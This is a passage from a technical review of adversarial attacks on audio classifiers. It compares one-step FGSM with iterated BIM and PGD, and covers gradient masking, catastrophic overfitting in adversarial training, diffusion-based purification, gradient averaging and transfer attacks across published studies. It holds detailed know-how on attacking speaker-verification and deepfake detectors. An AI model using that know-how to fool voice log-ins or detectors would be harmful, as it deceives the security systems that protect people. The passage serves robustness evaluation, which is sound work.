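Across this range, ε grows by a factor of 2,000, or 66 dB, but the increase lowered the ResNet34's accuracy under FGSM by only 12 points. On a smaller network whose final layers had some extra training on noisy speech, accuracy under FGSM rose from 90.0% at ε = 0.001 to 93.4% at ε = 0.1, although true robust accuracy can't rise with ε.

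BIM found a harmful perturbation within ε = 0.01 for every recording that the ResNet34 had classified correctly, so the network's robust accuracy at that budget was zero. An evaluator who ran only FGSM would have reported 95.6%. Joshi and colleagues conclude that undefended systems are "inherently robust to FGSM", which is accurate for that attack but is little evidence of the networks' robustness to perturbations of that size.

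They also tested speaker verification. Without an attack, the equal error rate was 2.2%. At ε = 0.0001, FGSM raised it to 18.7% and BIM to 48.9%, where 50% is no better than guessing. FGSM did far more harm here than at the same ε in the identification task. The error rate under FGSM rose to 38.0% at ε = 0.001 but barely changed at ε = 0.01, where it was 38.2%. Under BIM, it reached 50% at both.

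Iterated attacks had similar effects across the speaker studies, but the effect of FGSM varied widely. Jati and colleagues, using a budget of ε = 0.002, report that accuracy fell from 94% to 25% under FGSM and to 0% under 100 steps of PGD. In two other studies, which used different networks, FGSM left 36.9% accuracy at ε = 0.004 and 95.6% at ε = 0.01, so it did the least damage in the study with the largest budget. The networks, the number of speakers and the recordings all differed, so the cause is hard to isolate, but FGSM's result on one speaker classifier is a poor guide to its result on another.

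### Two separate curves

Plotting accuracy against the number of steps at a fixed ε shows whether the attack has converged. Plotting accuracy against ε with a fixed number of steps shows how robust the model is to larger perturbations. *Adversarial defense for deep speaker recognition using hybrid adversarial training* (2020) plots both, mainly to compare defences.

There is less evidence for the first curve on undefended audio classifiers. In Shamsabadi and colleagues' test, ten steps of BIM brought accuracy close to zero, but they report no other step count. A harder goal can require many more steps. Armory's *Audio ASR Baseline Evaluation*, a set of reference results from a toolkit for testing robustness, includes a targeted attack on the speech recogniser Deep Speech 2. Armory appears to count errors against the attacker's chosen phrase, so a lower error rate means a more successful attack.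 The rate was 0.63 when the attack's first stage ran for 100 steps, 0.20 for 200 and 0.11 for 400.

For the second curve, Armory ran PGD against Deep Speech 2 at three SNRs, with 100 recordings at each. The measure is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. It can exceed 1 if the recogniser adds many words.

| PGD attack | No attack | 40 dB | 30 dB | 20 dB |
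|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, one channel | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Untargeted, several channels | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| Targeted, one channel | 0.11 | 0.88 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| Targeted, several channels | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

These figures don't convert into classification accuracy. An error rate of 0.46 could mean that about half the words in every recording are wrong, or that nearly all the words are wrong in about half the recordings and the rest are fine. A classifier gives each recording one label, which is either right or wrong.

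In the first row, the error rate is flat between 30 and 20 dB SNR, even though the perturbations become three times as strong. The third row shows that this reflects a weak search and not a limit to the damage. For the targeted attacks, Armory aimed at a random phrase but still counted errors against the true transcript. On one channel, the targeted attack produced more than twice the error rate of the untargeted attack at every SNR. An untargeted attacker with the same budget could have used those perturbations, so the untargeted search missed much more harmful options.

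In a second test on Deep Speech 2, the attacker changed a few key words to reverse a sentence's meaning, for example from "good person" to "bad person". The transcript contradicted the original sentence 53% of the time at 40 dB, 95% at 30 dB and 98% at 20 dB. Each run could take up to 500 steps, but the step size rose from 0.01 at 40 dB to 0.05 at 20 dB, so these results don't isolate the effect of the perturbation budget.

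Recent speech studies routinely include such sweeps. Nafez and colleagues tested speech recognisers at five levels from 17 to 37 dB, and Mousavi and colleagues tested their main classifier at five levels from 24 to 36 dB.

### Why accuracy reaches zero so quickly

Let m be a clip's margin, the score of the correct label minus the highest wrong score, and let h be the gradient of that margin with respect to the waveform. By the linear approximation, the smallest ε that changes the label is about

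ε* = m / (|h₁| + |h₂| + … + |h_d|).

Suppose the margin is 4 and the entries of h have an average magnitude of 0.5 over 16,000 samples. Their magnitudes then sum to 8,000, and ε* is 0.0005. An attacker with ε = 0.005 has ten times the budget needed, and a single step of size ε/5 is twice as large as ε*. The approximation may fail over that distance, as it does for FGSM, but an iterated attack can change direction between steps and needs to find only one misclassified input within a very large budget.

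Joshi and colleagues' results are consistent with this. BIM fooled the ResNet34 on 85% of recordings at ε = 0.001. Those perturbations are also allowed at ε = 0.01, so at least 85% of recordings had a successful perturbation no larger than a tenth of that budget.

Once accuracy is at zero, a better attack can't lower it further. Ten steps then give the same score as 1,000, and a mediocre step size gives the same score as a good one. In Jati and colleagues' experiment, PGD reduced accuracy to 0% and another strong iterated attack reduced it to 2%. These results give almost no information about how the two attacks would compare on a harder problem.

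Differences between models also disappear when the perturbation budget is large. Under BIM at ε = 0.01, all five of Joshi and colleagues' individual networks scored between 0.0% and 0.2%. At ε = 0.001, they ranged from 2.2% to 30.5%. An undefended model is therefore useful for checking that an attack works, but comparing strong attacks on it requires a budget small enough that the model still classifies some clips correctly.

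Not every undefended model falls to zero. Han (2025), in *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification*, attacked two networks on a newer version of the archive that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues used, also with a limit of 0.1:

| Network | Clean | FGSM | BIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionTime | 0.823 | 0.486 | 0.453 | 0.437 |
| ResNet18 (fewer datasets) | 0.807 | 0.500 | 0.492 | 0.495 |

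These figures are averages over many datasets, which may include some where accuracy collapsed and others, such as those with very short series, where it barely changed. Iteration also helped much less than in the 2019 study. On ResNet18, PGD beat FGSM by only half a point.

### Why there is no general scaling law

The published results don't support a single scaling law, either for how much accuracy falls with each doubling of the number of steps or for how much more damage an iterated attack does than FGSM.

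The gap between FGSM and PGD depends partly on the shape of the model's loss. It is zero for a linear classifier, because FGSM is already exact there. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) includes a logistic regression model whose accuracy was 68.82% under both attacks at a strength of 0.2 and 64.12% under both at 0.3. On Joshi and colleagues' ResNet34 at ε = 0.01, the gap was 95.6 points.

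The gap between FGSM and BIM also depends on ε, but it doesn't grow steadily. For Joshi and colleagues' transformer, it was 14 points at ε = 0.0001, 60 at 0.001 and 76 at 0.01, then fell to 50 at 0.1 and 32 at 0.2. Any such gap starts at zero, because neither attack can change the input when ε = 0. Here it grew while BIM reduced accuracy faster than FGSM, then shrank once BIM had brought accuracy to zero and FGSM continued to reduce it.

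*Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) measured the early part of this pattern in image classifiers. The perturbations from FGSM and seven-step PGD pointed in similar directions at small ε and became less similar as ε increased. Sometimes the one-step attack is stronger than the iterated one. In tests on models that combine sound and video, *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* (2025) found that iterated FGSM "cannot always beat FGSM", even in white-box attacks.

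A curve fitted to one model's results could still describe that model within the range of budgets and steps tested. It would apply to another classifier only if the two models' losses had similar shapes, which the speaker studies give little reason to expect.

### Comparisons with unequal settings

Some comparisons say little about iteration because the attacks had different budgets or because the iterated attack couldn't use its budget properly. *GENADA* (2026), a paper on attacking time series, gives a simple condition for an attack with T steps of size α:

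ε/T ≤ α ≤ ε.

The lower limit lets the attack reach the edge of the budget from the clean input, and the upper limit keeps the first step from overshooting that edge. An attack can satisfy both limits and still stop before it converges.

An earlier version of *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), which uses cybersecurity data rather than audio, found PGD weaker than FGSM. After a reviewer questioned this result, the researchers ran ten steps of PGD at five step sizes (α) from 0.005 to 0.1. PGD grew stronger as α increased, and overtook FGSM once α reached 0.05.

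Steps too short for the larger budgets are a simpler explanation than the one they give, which is clipping at small budgets. Clipping only stops a value from going past the edge of the budget, so the value can still get there. At ε = 0.30, ten steps of 0.01 cover only 0.10, a third of the distance. Reaching the edge in ten steps takes a step size of at least 0.03, and the first value they tried above that was 0.05.

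In Han's time-series study, FGSM changed each value by 0.1 in one step, while BIM and PGD changed it by 0.0005 per step and so needed 200 steps to reach the limit of 0.1. Han says that the attacks ran for "1000 epochs". If that means 1,000 steps, they had five times as many as they needed, and the comparison is reasonable. For adversarial training, however, Han used only 40 PGD steps. If the step size was the same, those steps could move a value only a fifth of the way to the limit, so the model was trained on much smaller perturbations than it was later tested on.

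Han's results also give a rough idea of how much these scores vary. BIM and PGD had the same step size and limit, and the perturbations started within ±0.001 of zero, so the two attacks should have been nearly identical, but their results on InceptionTime differed by 1.6 points. PGD's half-point advantage over FGSM on ResNet18 is therefore too small to be good evidence that PGD is the stronger attack.

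The problems are more serious in *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection* (Uddin, Farooq and Malik, 2025), a benchmark of twelve synthetic-speech detectors. It used ε from 0.001 to 0.2 for FGSM and from 0.003 to 0.06 for PGD, so FGSM's largest budget was about 10 dB louder than PGD's and its smallest about 10 dB quieter. The main results give one figure per attack for each detector and dataset, without the corresponding ε. The stated PGD step size is 20, which is hundreds of times larger than PGD's largest budget and may actually be the number of steps.

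The benchmark reports AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random fake recording and a random genuine one in the right order, which is 0.5 for guessing. For the six detectors that read waveforms, average AUC fell from 0.75 to 0.35 under FGSM and 0.09 under PGD. PGD was probably the stronger attack, since the gap is large and appears on all five datasets, but the size of the gap can't be attributed to the extra steps.

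For the six detectors that read spectrograms, average AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.36 under FGSM and 0.35 under PGD. These numbers are doubtful, so they are not good evidence that iteration adds nothing on spectrograms. On one of the five datasets, each spectrogram detector has the same AUC and error rate, to two decimal places, under all four gradient-based attacks in the benchmark. Four different attacks are very unlikely to agree this closely on six detectors, so a copying or processing error is more plausible.

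The measured distortion doesn't match the stated budgets either. If no sample changes by more than 0.001, the mean squared error can't exceed 0.001², or 0.000001. Uddin and colleagues report errors between 0.0017 and 0.0098 for FGSM with ε = 0.001, and the same five values, one per dataset, for PGD with three times that ε. Most of the measured error probably comes from something other than the attack, such as a conversion step that both sets of recordings went through.

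Equal budgets don't guarantee a fair comparison. *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks* (2026) set ε = 0.01 for both FGSM and PGD in tests on spoken commands, urban sounds and speaker verification. PGD took ten steps, but each step was also 0.01, the largest that *GENADA*'s condition allows. If PGD started from the clean recording, its first step would be identical to FGSM, and each later step could again move a sample by the full budget. In the two-sample example, a step size of ε made the attack alternate between the same two points forever. PGD may still beat FGSM with this setting, but a smaller step size would be a fairer test of what the other nine gradients add.

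## Why one-step tests mislead on defended classifiers

One-step tests overstate the robustness of most undefended classifiers. They can overstate it even more for a defended classifier, because the defence may have changed the gradients that FGSM relies on.

The best-known defence is adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked clips as well as, or instead of, clean ones. Ideally, the trainer would minimise the worst-case loss within the budget, averaged over all training clips. Nobody can compute that loss exactly, so the trainer attacks the current network and adjusts its parameters to lower the loss on the perturbations the attack finds. FGSM is tempting because a training update with it takes only two gradients (one for the attack and one for the parameters), while an update with ten steps of PGD takes about 11.

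### How a network can defeat a single step

Training on FGSM examples rewards a network for having a low loss at one perturbation per clip. The network can achieve this by becoming robust to all perturbations within the budget, or by changing its gradient so that FGSM produces a harmless one. The second outcome is a form of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients fail to lead attacks to small harmful perturbations that still exist.

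The two-sample example shows why training might favour masking. Its margin was 0.6 − a − 0.2b + 1.2ab, and FGSM moved it from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where the margin was still 0.6. Compare it with a classifier whose margin is 0.6 − 0.2a − 0.2b, which never falls below 0.2 within the budget. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss at margin m is ln(1 + e^(−m)), which gives:

| Classifier | Clean loss | Loss under FGSM | Worst loss within the budget |
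|---|---|---|---|
| Masked: 0.6 − a − 0.2b + 1.2ab | 0.44 | 0.44 | 1.62 |
| Robust: 0.6 − 0.2a − 0.2b | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

A trainer who uses FGSM sees only the first two columns and would prefer the masked classifier. With PGD, the trainer would usually find the harmful point (1, −1) and prefer the robust one.

Tramèr and colleagues described this failure in image classifiers in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017). FGSM training could produce networks whose loss surface was sharply curved near the training images. FGSM then generated only weak perturbations, so the networks were never trained against strong ones. According to *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022), Tramèr's group also tried adding a random step before the gradient step, but the resulting networks were still vulnerable to iterated attacks.

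FGSM training can also go wrong through label leaking, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio described in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016). FGSM computes its perturbation from the correct label, so the perturbation carries information about that label. If the attack adds a similar faint pattern to every clip of one speaker, the network can learn to identify the speaker by the pattern and ignore the voice. The perturbation then helps the network instead of just being harmless, as it is under masking. One symptom is higher accuracy on attacked clips than on clean ones. An iterated attack's perturbation depends on many gradients, so it is probably harder for a network to recognise.

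### Catastrophic overfitting

In *Fast Is Better than Free* (2020), Wong, Rice and Kolter found that FGSM training can work well for a while before the network suddenly loses its robustness to iterated attacks, even though it still resists FGSM. They called this catastrophic overfitting and found that starting FGSM from a random point within the budget seemed to prevent it.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed that training with random starts still collapses at larger budgets, and proposed a penalty that keeps gradients aligned across the budget. In de Jorge and colleagues' tests, training with random starts failed at ε = 8/255 on two standard sets of small photographs and at 6/255 on a set of house numbers. They trace part of the weakness to clipping. When the random start has already moved a value close to the edge of the budget, clipping can cut off much of the FGSM step, and the result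 resembles random noise. Their method adds stronger noise (up to 2ε), takes a full FGSM step from there and doesn't clip. It matched or beat the alignment penalty with a third of the computation.

De Jorge and colleagues' result also counts against Andriushchenko and Flammarion's suggestion that random starts help by making the perturbations smaller, which keeps them in the region where the loss is nearly linear. Training didn't collapse even though de Jorge and colleagues used larger perturbations than ordinary random starts produce.

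The most detailed account of the collapse comes from Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*. Pan trained an image classifier with plain FGSM at ε = 8/255, following the protocol of *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), a comparison of fast training methods. Accuracy under ten steps of PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one pass through the training data. Pan then repeated the training and saved the network every 100 batches. Between the last healthy copy and the next one:

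| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under PGD-10 | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine between the FGSM and PGD-10 directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

A cosine of zero means that FGSM's perturbation was orthogonal to the one PGD found. From then on, the model was in effect training on clean images. Clean accuracy improved as a result, and accuracy under FGSM also rose, so nothing in the training record looked wrong.

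A short iterated attack also failed to reveal the collapse. Accuracy under three steps of PGD rose to 86% while PGD-10 was breaking the model. Pan's three steps were 2/255 each, so they could move the input by at most 6/255, less than the budget of 8/255. Ten steps of that size can use the whole budget and change direction along the way.

Pan attributes the collapse to the training loss being nearly the same for the robust and collapsed networks. Pan moved in a straight line between the collapsed network's parameters and a running average of its past parameters, which was still robust. Along that line, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, while robustness to PGD-10 fell by 69% to 77%. The collapsed network did not have the lower training loss. FGSM training favors the masked classifier in the two-sample example, but Pan's measurements suggest that in real training the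 parameters can drift into the masked region without such an incentive, because nothing pushes them back.

The measurements are more convincing than the theory built on them. Pan's argument for why the running average stays robust assumes that the drift has no preferred direction, but Pan says this assumption fails for plain FGSM training, which is the method measured here. Resetting the parameters to their average rescued a modified training method but not plain FGSM. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) instead compares the collapse to a backdoor, a pattern that a network has learned to treat as a signal for a particular output. On this view, the network overfits to the FGSM perturbation itself, which is close to the older idea of label leaking. Both accounts could be right, since Pan's describes how the parameters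 reach the collapsed state and the other describes what the network does afterwards.

FGSM training doesn't always collapse. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* found it surprisingly stable for fine-tuning image networks already trained on other data. Even when training does collapse, a trainer who checks each version of the model with an iterated attack can keep the best one. In Pan's comparison, plain FGSM training reached 37% robust accuracy this way, against 44% for PGD training. *SORA* notes that adversarial training with iterated attacks can also collapse, though less often.

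### FGSM training on 251 speakers

The clearest audio example is *Adversarial defense for deep speaker recognition using hybrid adversarial training*, by Pal, Jati and colleagues. They trained convolutional networks to identify 251 speakers from 100 hours of read English, with a tenth of each speaker's recordings held back for testing. The attacks changed the waveform by at most ε = 0.002, for an SNR of about 30 dB. The networks differed only in the attack they trained against (all figures are accuracy in percent):

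| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD-10 | PGD-20 | PGD-40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.55 | 6.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| FGSM | 97.64 | 57.04 | 14.86 | 11.05 | 9.59 |
| PGD-10 | 97.30 | 88.78 | 78.22 | 76.62 | 75.55 |

Testing with FGSM overstates how well FGSM training works. The training raises accuracy under FGSM from 6% to 57%, but the trained network classifies fewer than 10% of the clips correctly under 40 steps of PGD. The PGD-trained network is also more accurate under FGSM than under PGD, but the gap is 13 points instead of 47. Compared with FGSM training, PGD training added this robustness with very little loss of accuracy on clean recordings.

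The FGSM-trained network's result is less extreme than catastrophic overfitting in image classifiers. A fully collapsed network resists FGSM almost completely, but this one still lost 41 points to it. It also shows no sign of strong label leaking, which would bring accuracy under FGSM close to or above clean accuracy. Partial masking would fit these figures, but so would the simpler explanation that the network trained on weak perturbations and learned to resist only weak ones. Pal and colleagues don't report accuracy during training, so we can't tell whether the network was ever more robust than this.

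FGSM ranked the defences, including two others from the study, in the same order as PGD-40 did. But its robustness figures were wrong, and someone deciding whether a voice log-in is safe needs accurate figures.

Pal and colleagues checked their own defence, which combines three losses, for gradient masking. They looked for three signs of a healthy model:

- Transfer attacks do less damage than white-box attacks.
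- Iterated attacks do more damage than FGSM.
- Accuracy approaches zero as the budget grows.

The second check can reveal masking that defeats iterated attacks, but it can't show that a one-step score is trustworthy. The FGSM-trained network also passes the check (9.59% against 57.04%), and a collapsed image classifier would too.

The transfer check was also weak. Perturbations made on the undefended network left the PGD-trained network at its clean accuracy of 97.30%, so they revealed little about its weak points. The third check is sounder, since an attack with a large enough perturbation budget can replace the recording entirely. Alfonso Sallo and colleagues likewise found that attacks with no limit on perturbation size could fool adversarially trained environmental-sound classifiers more than 90% of the time.

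### When more steps don't help

One defence in the same study generated its training perturbations with a different loss, called feature scattering. The attacker perturbs a batch of clips to push the network's outputs for the clean and perturbed batches as far apart as possible. The distance between the two sets of outputs is the total dissimilarity between matched outputs, using the matching that makes this total smallest. This loss never uses the labels, so the perturbations can't leak them.

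Pal and colleagues then attacked the resulting network with three different losses. The margin loss, adapted from an attack by Carlini and Wagner, reduces the gap between the correct speaker's score and the highest wrong score. Accuracy was:

| Loss used by the attacker | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature scattering | 96.81% | 96.51% | 96.47% |
| Cross-entropy | 60.69% | 55.28% | 53.19% |
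| Margin | 38.45% | 35.68% | 32.54% |

Forty steps of the feature-scattering attack left accuracy slightly higher than it was on clean recordings (96.12%). But ten steps with the margin loss made the network misclassify most of the clips, so the flat first row is not proof that the attack has converged and the network is robust. Changing the loss affected accuracy far more than quadrupling the number of steps.

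An attack that works perfectly on an undefended model can be almost useless on a defended one. Ten steps of the feature-scattering attack brought the undefended network's accuracy to zero, but the attack was weak against the defended networks. Pal and colleagues explain that on those networks it pushed the outputs away from where they started without pushing them towards any particular wrong speaker.

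No single loss gave the strongest attack on every network. On the PGD-trained network, accuracy after 40 steps was nearly the same under the cross-entropy and margin attacks, at 75.55% and 75.34%. On the FGSM-trained network, the cross-entropy attack was stronger, reducing accuracy to 9.59%, compared with 12.37% for the margin attack.

### Purifying spoken digits

Unlike adversarial training, purification leaves the classifier unchanged and tries to clean each recording before the classifier receives it. *Defending Against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents AudioPure, a purifier built from a diffusion model, which is a network that learns to generate sound by removing noise in many small steps.

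AudioPure first adds random noise to the incoming recording x:

x_noisy = √ᾱ · x + √(1 − ᾱ) · z,

where z is Gaussian noise and ᾱ falls from near 1 towards 0 as the number of noising steps grows. The diffusion model then removes the noise over the same number of steps, and the result goes to the classifier. The noise should swamp the carefully chosen signs of the perturbation but leave the speech recoverable, and the denoiser should then return something close to ordinary speech.

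The waveform purifier uses three noising steps by default. If it follows the noise schedule that Wu and colleagues give for their spectrogram version, those steps add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.024, or 12 times the attacker's ε of 0.002. The noise must be strong enough to disrupt the attack without destroying the word. In tests with PGD-10 at ε = 0.002, accuracy was 94% with one noising step and 67% with ten. At ε = 0.016, one step gave no protection, and accuracy peaked at 69% with five steps.

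Wu and colleagues tested two purifiers on recordings of the digits zero to nine. One cleaned the waveform and the other cleaned the mel spectrogram. They compared both with a classifier trained on PGD-10 examples. At ε = 0.002, accuracy in percent was:

| Defence | Clean | PGD-10 | PGD-20 | PGD-30 | PGD-50 | PGD-70 | PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
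| Adversarial training | 100 | 86 | 79 | 78 | 74 | 72 | 71 |
| Waveform purifier | 97 | 89 | 89 | 89 | 85 | 84 | 84 |
| Spectrogram purifier | 99 | 92 | 84 | 78 | 75 | 72 | 71 |

After ten steps of PGD, the spectrogram purifier looks like the best defence. By 20 steps the waveform purifier has overtaken it, and by 100 steps the spectrogram purifier is 13 points behind and no better than adversarial training. In the speaker study, a weak attack gave the right ranking but the wrong amounts. Here, ten-step PGD, which many papers treat as a strong attack, is too weak to get even the ranking right.

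The undefended classifier's accuracy was 3% after ten steps and 1% after 20, so an evaluator who used that model to choose the number of steps would have stopped far too early when testing the defended classifier.

Wu and colleagues tried L∞ attacks of up to 150 steps and found that accuracy levelled off after about 70 steps. Under an L2 limit of 0.253, the spectrogram purifier's accuracy fell from 74% after ten steps to 54% after 50 and 49% after 100, and it may fall further with more steps.

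A black-box result in the same study suggests that the shorter PGD runs missed successful attacks on the waveform purifier. The purifier had 86% accuracy under FAKEBOB, which estimates gradients from queries, and 89% under 10 to 30 steps of white-box PGD. The gap is only three points, but white-box PGD should have lowered accuracy more, since a white-box attacker knows more about the model. It did so for adversarial training, where accuracy was 92% under FAKEBOB and 86% under PGD-10.

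The purifier was also less effective on a second dataset, which had recordings of four keywords. With two noising steps, PGD-10 cut accuracy from 91% on clean recordings to 61%.

### Averaging gradients over random runs

AudioPure draws new noise every time it runs, so the same recording can get a different label and gradient from one run to the next. An attacker who computes the gradient from one run is partly following that run's noise.

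The standard remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker tries to raise the average loss over the purifier's randomness, and estimates the gradient by averaging over m runs:

g = (1/m) · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_m),

where each gⱼ is the gradient through the purifier and classifier with fresh noise.

Suppose that the gradient for one audio sample averages 0.1 across runs but varies with a standard deviation of 1, following a normal distribution. A single run then gives the correct sign 54% of the time. Averaging 20 runs raises this to 67%, and averaging 100 raises it to 84%. Each run requires another gradient, so an attack with 100 steps and 20 runs per step computes 2,000 gradients per clip. Taking many small steps also averages out some of the noise, because each step uses a new run. FGSM doesn't benefit from this because it takes only one step, based on a single gradient.

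Wu and colleagues found that EOT barely changed AudioPure's accuracy at any number of runs they tried. Their long PGD attacks may have already averaged out most of the noise, or their gradients may have had a systematic error, which averaging can't remove.

There is some reason to suspect such an error. Ordinary backpropagation through a diffusion model can take too much memory because it must store the result of every denoising step. Wu and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which solves a second equation to reconstruct those results. The method is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) tested the adjoint method on DiffPure, the image purifier that AudioPure adapts. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% when they backpropagated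 directly through a version of the purifier with fewer denoising steps. Both attacks used PGD with averaged gradients, so the difference came from how the attacker computed each gradient.

The error in AudioPure's 84% could be much smaller, because its default setting has only three denoising steps. Having so few steps should also make direct backpropagation practical, so the size of the error is easy to test. Until someone runs that test, the levelling-off at 70 steps shows only that PGD had got as far as it could with those gradients.

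Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) is another shortcut that can mislead. It runs the real purifier forwards but replaces it with a simpler function when computing gradients, often one that returns its input unchanged. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), this works fairly well for smoothing filters and compression, whose output is close to their input, but badly for diffusion purifiers, which change even clean inputs considerably. Lee and Kim's results are consistent with this. DiffPure scored 81.45% under BPDA, about 35 points higher than with direct gradients.

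A stronger general-purpose attack doesn't necessarily help either. In Lee and Kim's tests, DiffPure kept 63.60% accuracy against AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks that includes APGD, but only 46.84% against PGD with averaged gradients. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes AutoAttack's difficulty with such defences to memory limits, randomness, and gradients that vanish or explode over many denoising steps. Later evaluations have moved towards exact gradients. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) combines PGD and EOT with a technique that saves memory without approximating the gradient, by storing only some intermediate results and recomputing the rest. Even so, *ADBM* (2024) judged earlier tests of DiffPure insufficient, including one that used the same memory-saving technique.

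### Later attacks on audio purifiers

An attacker can compute the perturbation on the classifier alone, ignoring the purifier that later cleans the recording. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and computes gradients through both the purifier and the classifier. Some papers call the first kind of attack white-box because the attacker knows the whole classifier, even though the attacker knows nothing about the defence.

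Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, tested both kinds on a speaker-verification network. They used 50 steps of BIM with momentum, at an L∞ limit of 30 units of 16-bit audio (about 0.0009). AudioPure used one noising step. Their own defence adds noise that a trained network has partly chosen for each recording, and the table gives two versions of it. The figures are equal error rates in percent, so lower is better for the defender:

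| Defence | No attack | Attack ignores the defence | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 | 69.35 | – |
| Random noise only | 2.95 | 3.80 | 41.60 |
| AudioPure | 2.90 | 3.85 | 10.40 |
| Learned noise, simple version | 4.30 | 6.70 | 53.30 |
| Learned noise, diffusion-style, two steps | 2.40 | 4.10 | 9.35 |

When the attack ignores the defence, adding random noise appears to work as well as AudioPure. Under the adaptive attack, the two defences differ by 31 points. That attack also nearly triples AudioPure's error rate, although AudioPure still blocks most of the attack.

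These results complicate one of the paper's main conclusions, that the noise provides most of AudioPure's protection and the slower denoising stage adds little. The evidence was an error rate of 4.05% without the denoiser and 3.85% with it, but both were measured under an attack that didn't account for the defence. Bai and colleagues didn't run the adaptive attack on AudioPure without its denoiser. The nearest comparison is random noise of similar strength, which failed badly.

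So the denoiser seems to matter against an adaptive attacker, but it isn't clear why. It may remove perturbations that noise alone leaves in place, or it may make the gradients harder to use, which would be masking. Bai and colleagues don't describe averaging gradients over random runs, though their momentum term partly does this by adding up gradients from earlier steps, each with different noise. A test with exact, averaged gradients and more steps would help distinguish these explanations.

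Heavy purification can also remove the traces that fake-speech detectors rely on. To limit this, Kayhan and Yan (2026), in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, first purify each recording lightly and measure how much the detector's score changes. They purify more strongly only if the change is large, which suggests an attack. Most of their tests assume the attacker does not know about the defence, but they report that it also remains effective against an adaptive attack. An adaptive attacker could try to keep the score change below the threshold or craft a perturbation that survives the stronger purification. An attack that simply backpropagates through the system could fail to find perturbations that stay below the threshold, because the threshold is an on-off decision with no useful gradient.

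In speech recognition, purification has done poorly even against attacks that don't use its gradients. Nafez and colleagues tested a diffusion purifier on Portuguese speech, with a recogniser fine-tuned for the language. With the purifier, the word error rate was 29.4% on clean recordings and 54.4% under attack, compared with 15.1% and 21.7% for their own defence. The perturbations were computed on another model, so masked gradients in the purifier couldn't have weakened the attack.

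## Cases where one step matches or beats many

An attacker with white-box access can always do at least as well as FGSM by running it alongside an iterated attack at the same ε and keeping whichever perturbation raises the loss more. BIM or PGD alone can do worse than FGSM if it stops early, overshoots or gets stuck, but a well-converged white-box run under the same limits usually does better. Iterated attacks may not keep this advantage in transfer attacks, where the attacker can't measure the target model's loss, or when the attacks being compared have different limits.

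### How extra steps can hurt transfer

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a source model and uses it against a victim model. Each extra step fits the perturbation more closely to the source model's loss. Some of what it fits reflects patterns in the sounds themselves, which the victim model has probably learned too, but the rest is specific to the source model.

Both outcomes are possible in the two-sample example. The source's margin is 0.6 − a − 0.2b + 1.2ab, and a negative margin means a wrong label. Suppose the victim's margin is 0.6 − 0.5a − 0.5b:

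| Attack on the source | (a, b) | Source margin | Victim margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| FGSM | (1, 1) | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| BIM, 4 steps | (1, −0.5) | −0.9 | 0.35 |
| BIM, 6 steps | (1, −1) | −1.4 | 0.6 |

FGSM fools only the victim, and BIM fools only the source. BIM's last two steps undo the little progress it had made against the victim. BIM lowers b to exploit the source's last term, 1.2ab, which the victim lacks. Against a victim with a similar term, BIM would beat FGSM. If the victim's margin were 0.6 − 0.8a − 0.2b + ab, FGSM would leave it at 0.6 and six steps of BIM would lower it to −1.

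Dong and colleagues found that, for image classifiers, raising the number of iterated FGSM steps from 1 to 10 gradually reduced the attack's success against networks other than the one used to craft the examples. Adding momentum kept that success high over the same range.

### Speaker recognition

*AS2T* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) tested transfer between 14 speaker-recognition models that covered five architectures and four kinds of input. It compared FGSM with PGD at every step count from 2 to 30, using ε = 0.002 and α = ε/5. PGD with few steps transferred worse than FGSM. Transfer generally improved with more steps, and PGD then overtook FGSM on some pairs of models, such as Ivector (an older statistical model) to an X-vector network, but not on others, such as a different X-vector network to HuBERT.

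The choice of models mattered far more than the number of steps. Transfer was strongest between two X-vector networks, where accuracy fell by 58.6 percentage points and 22 steps worked best. Perturbations computed on HuBERT lowered one ResNet34's accuracy by at most 0.7 points, whatever the number of steps. The step size, α, also mattered, at least where transfer worked. With 22 steps between the two X-vector networks, a very small or very large α weakened the attack.

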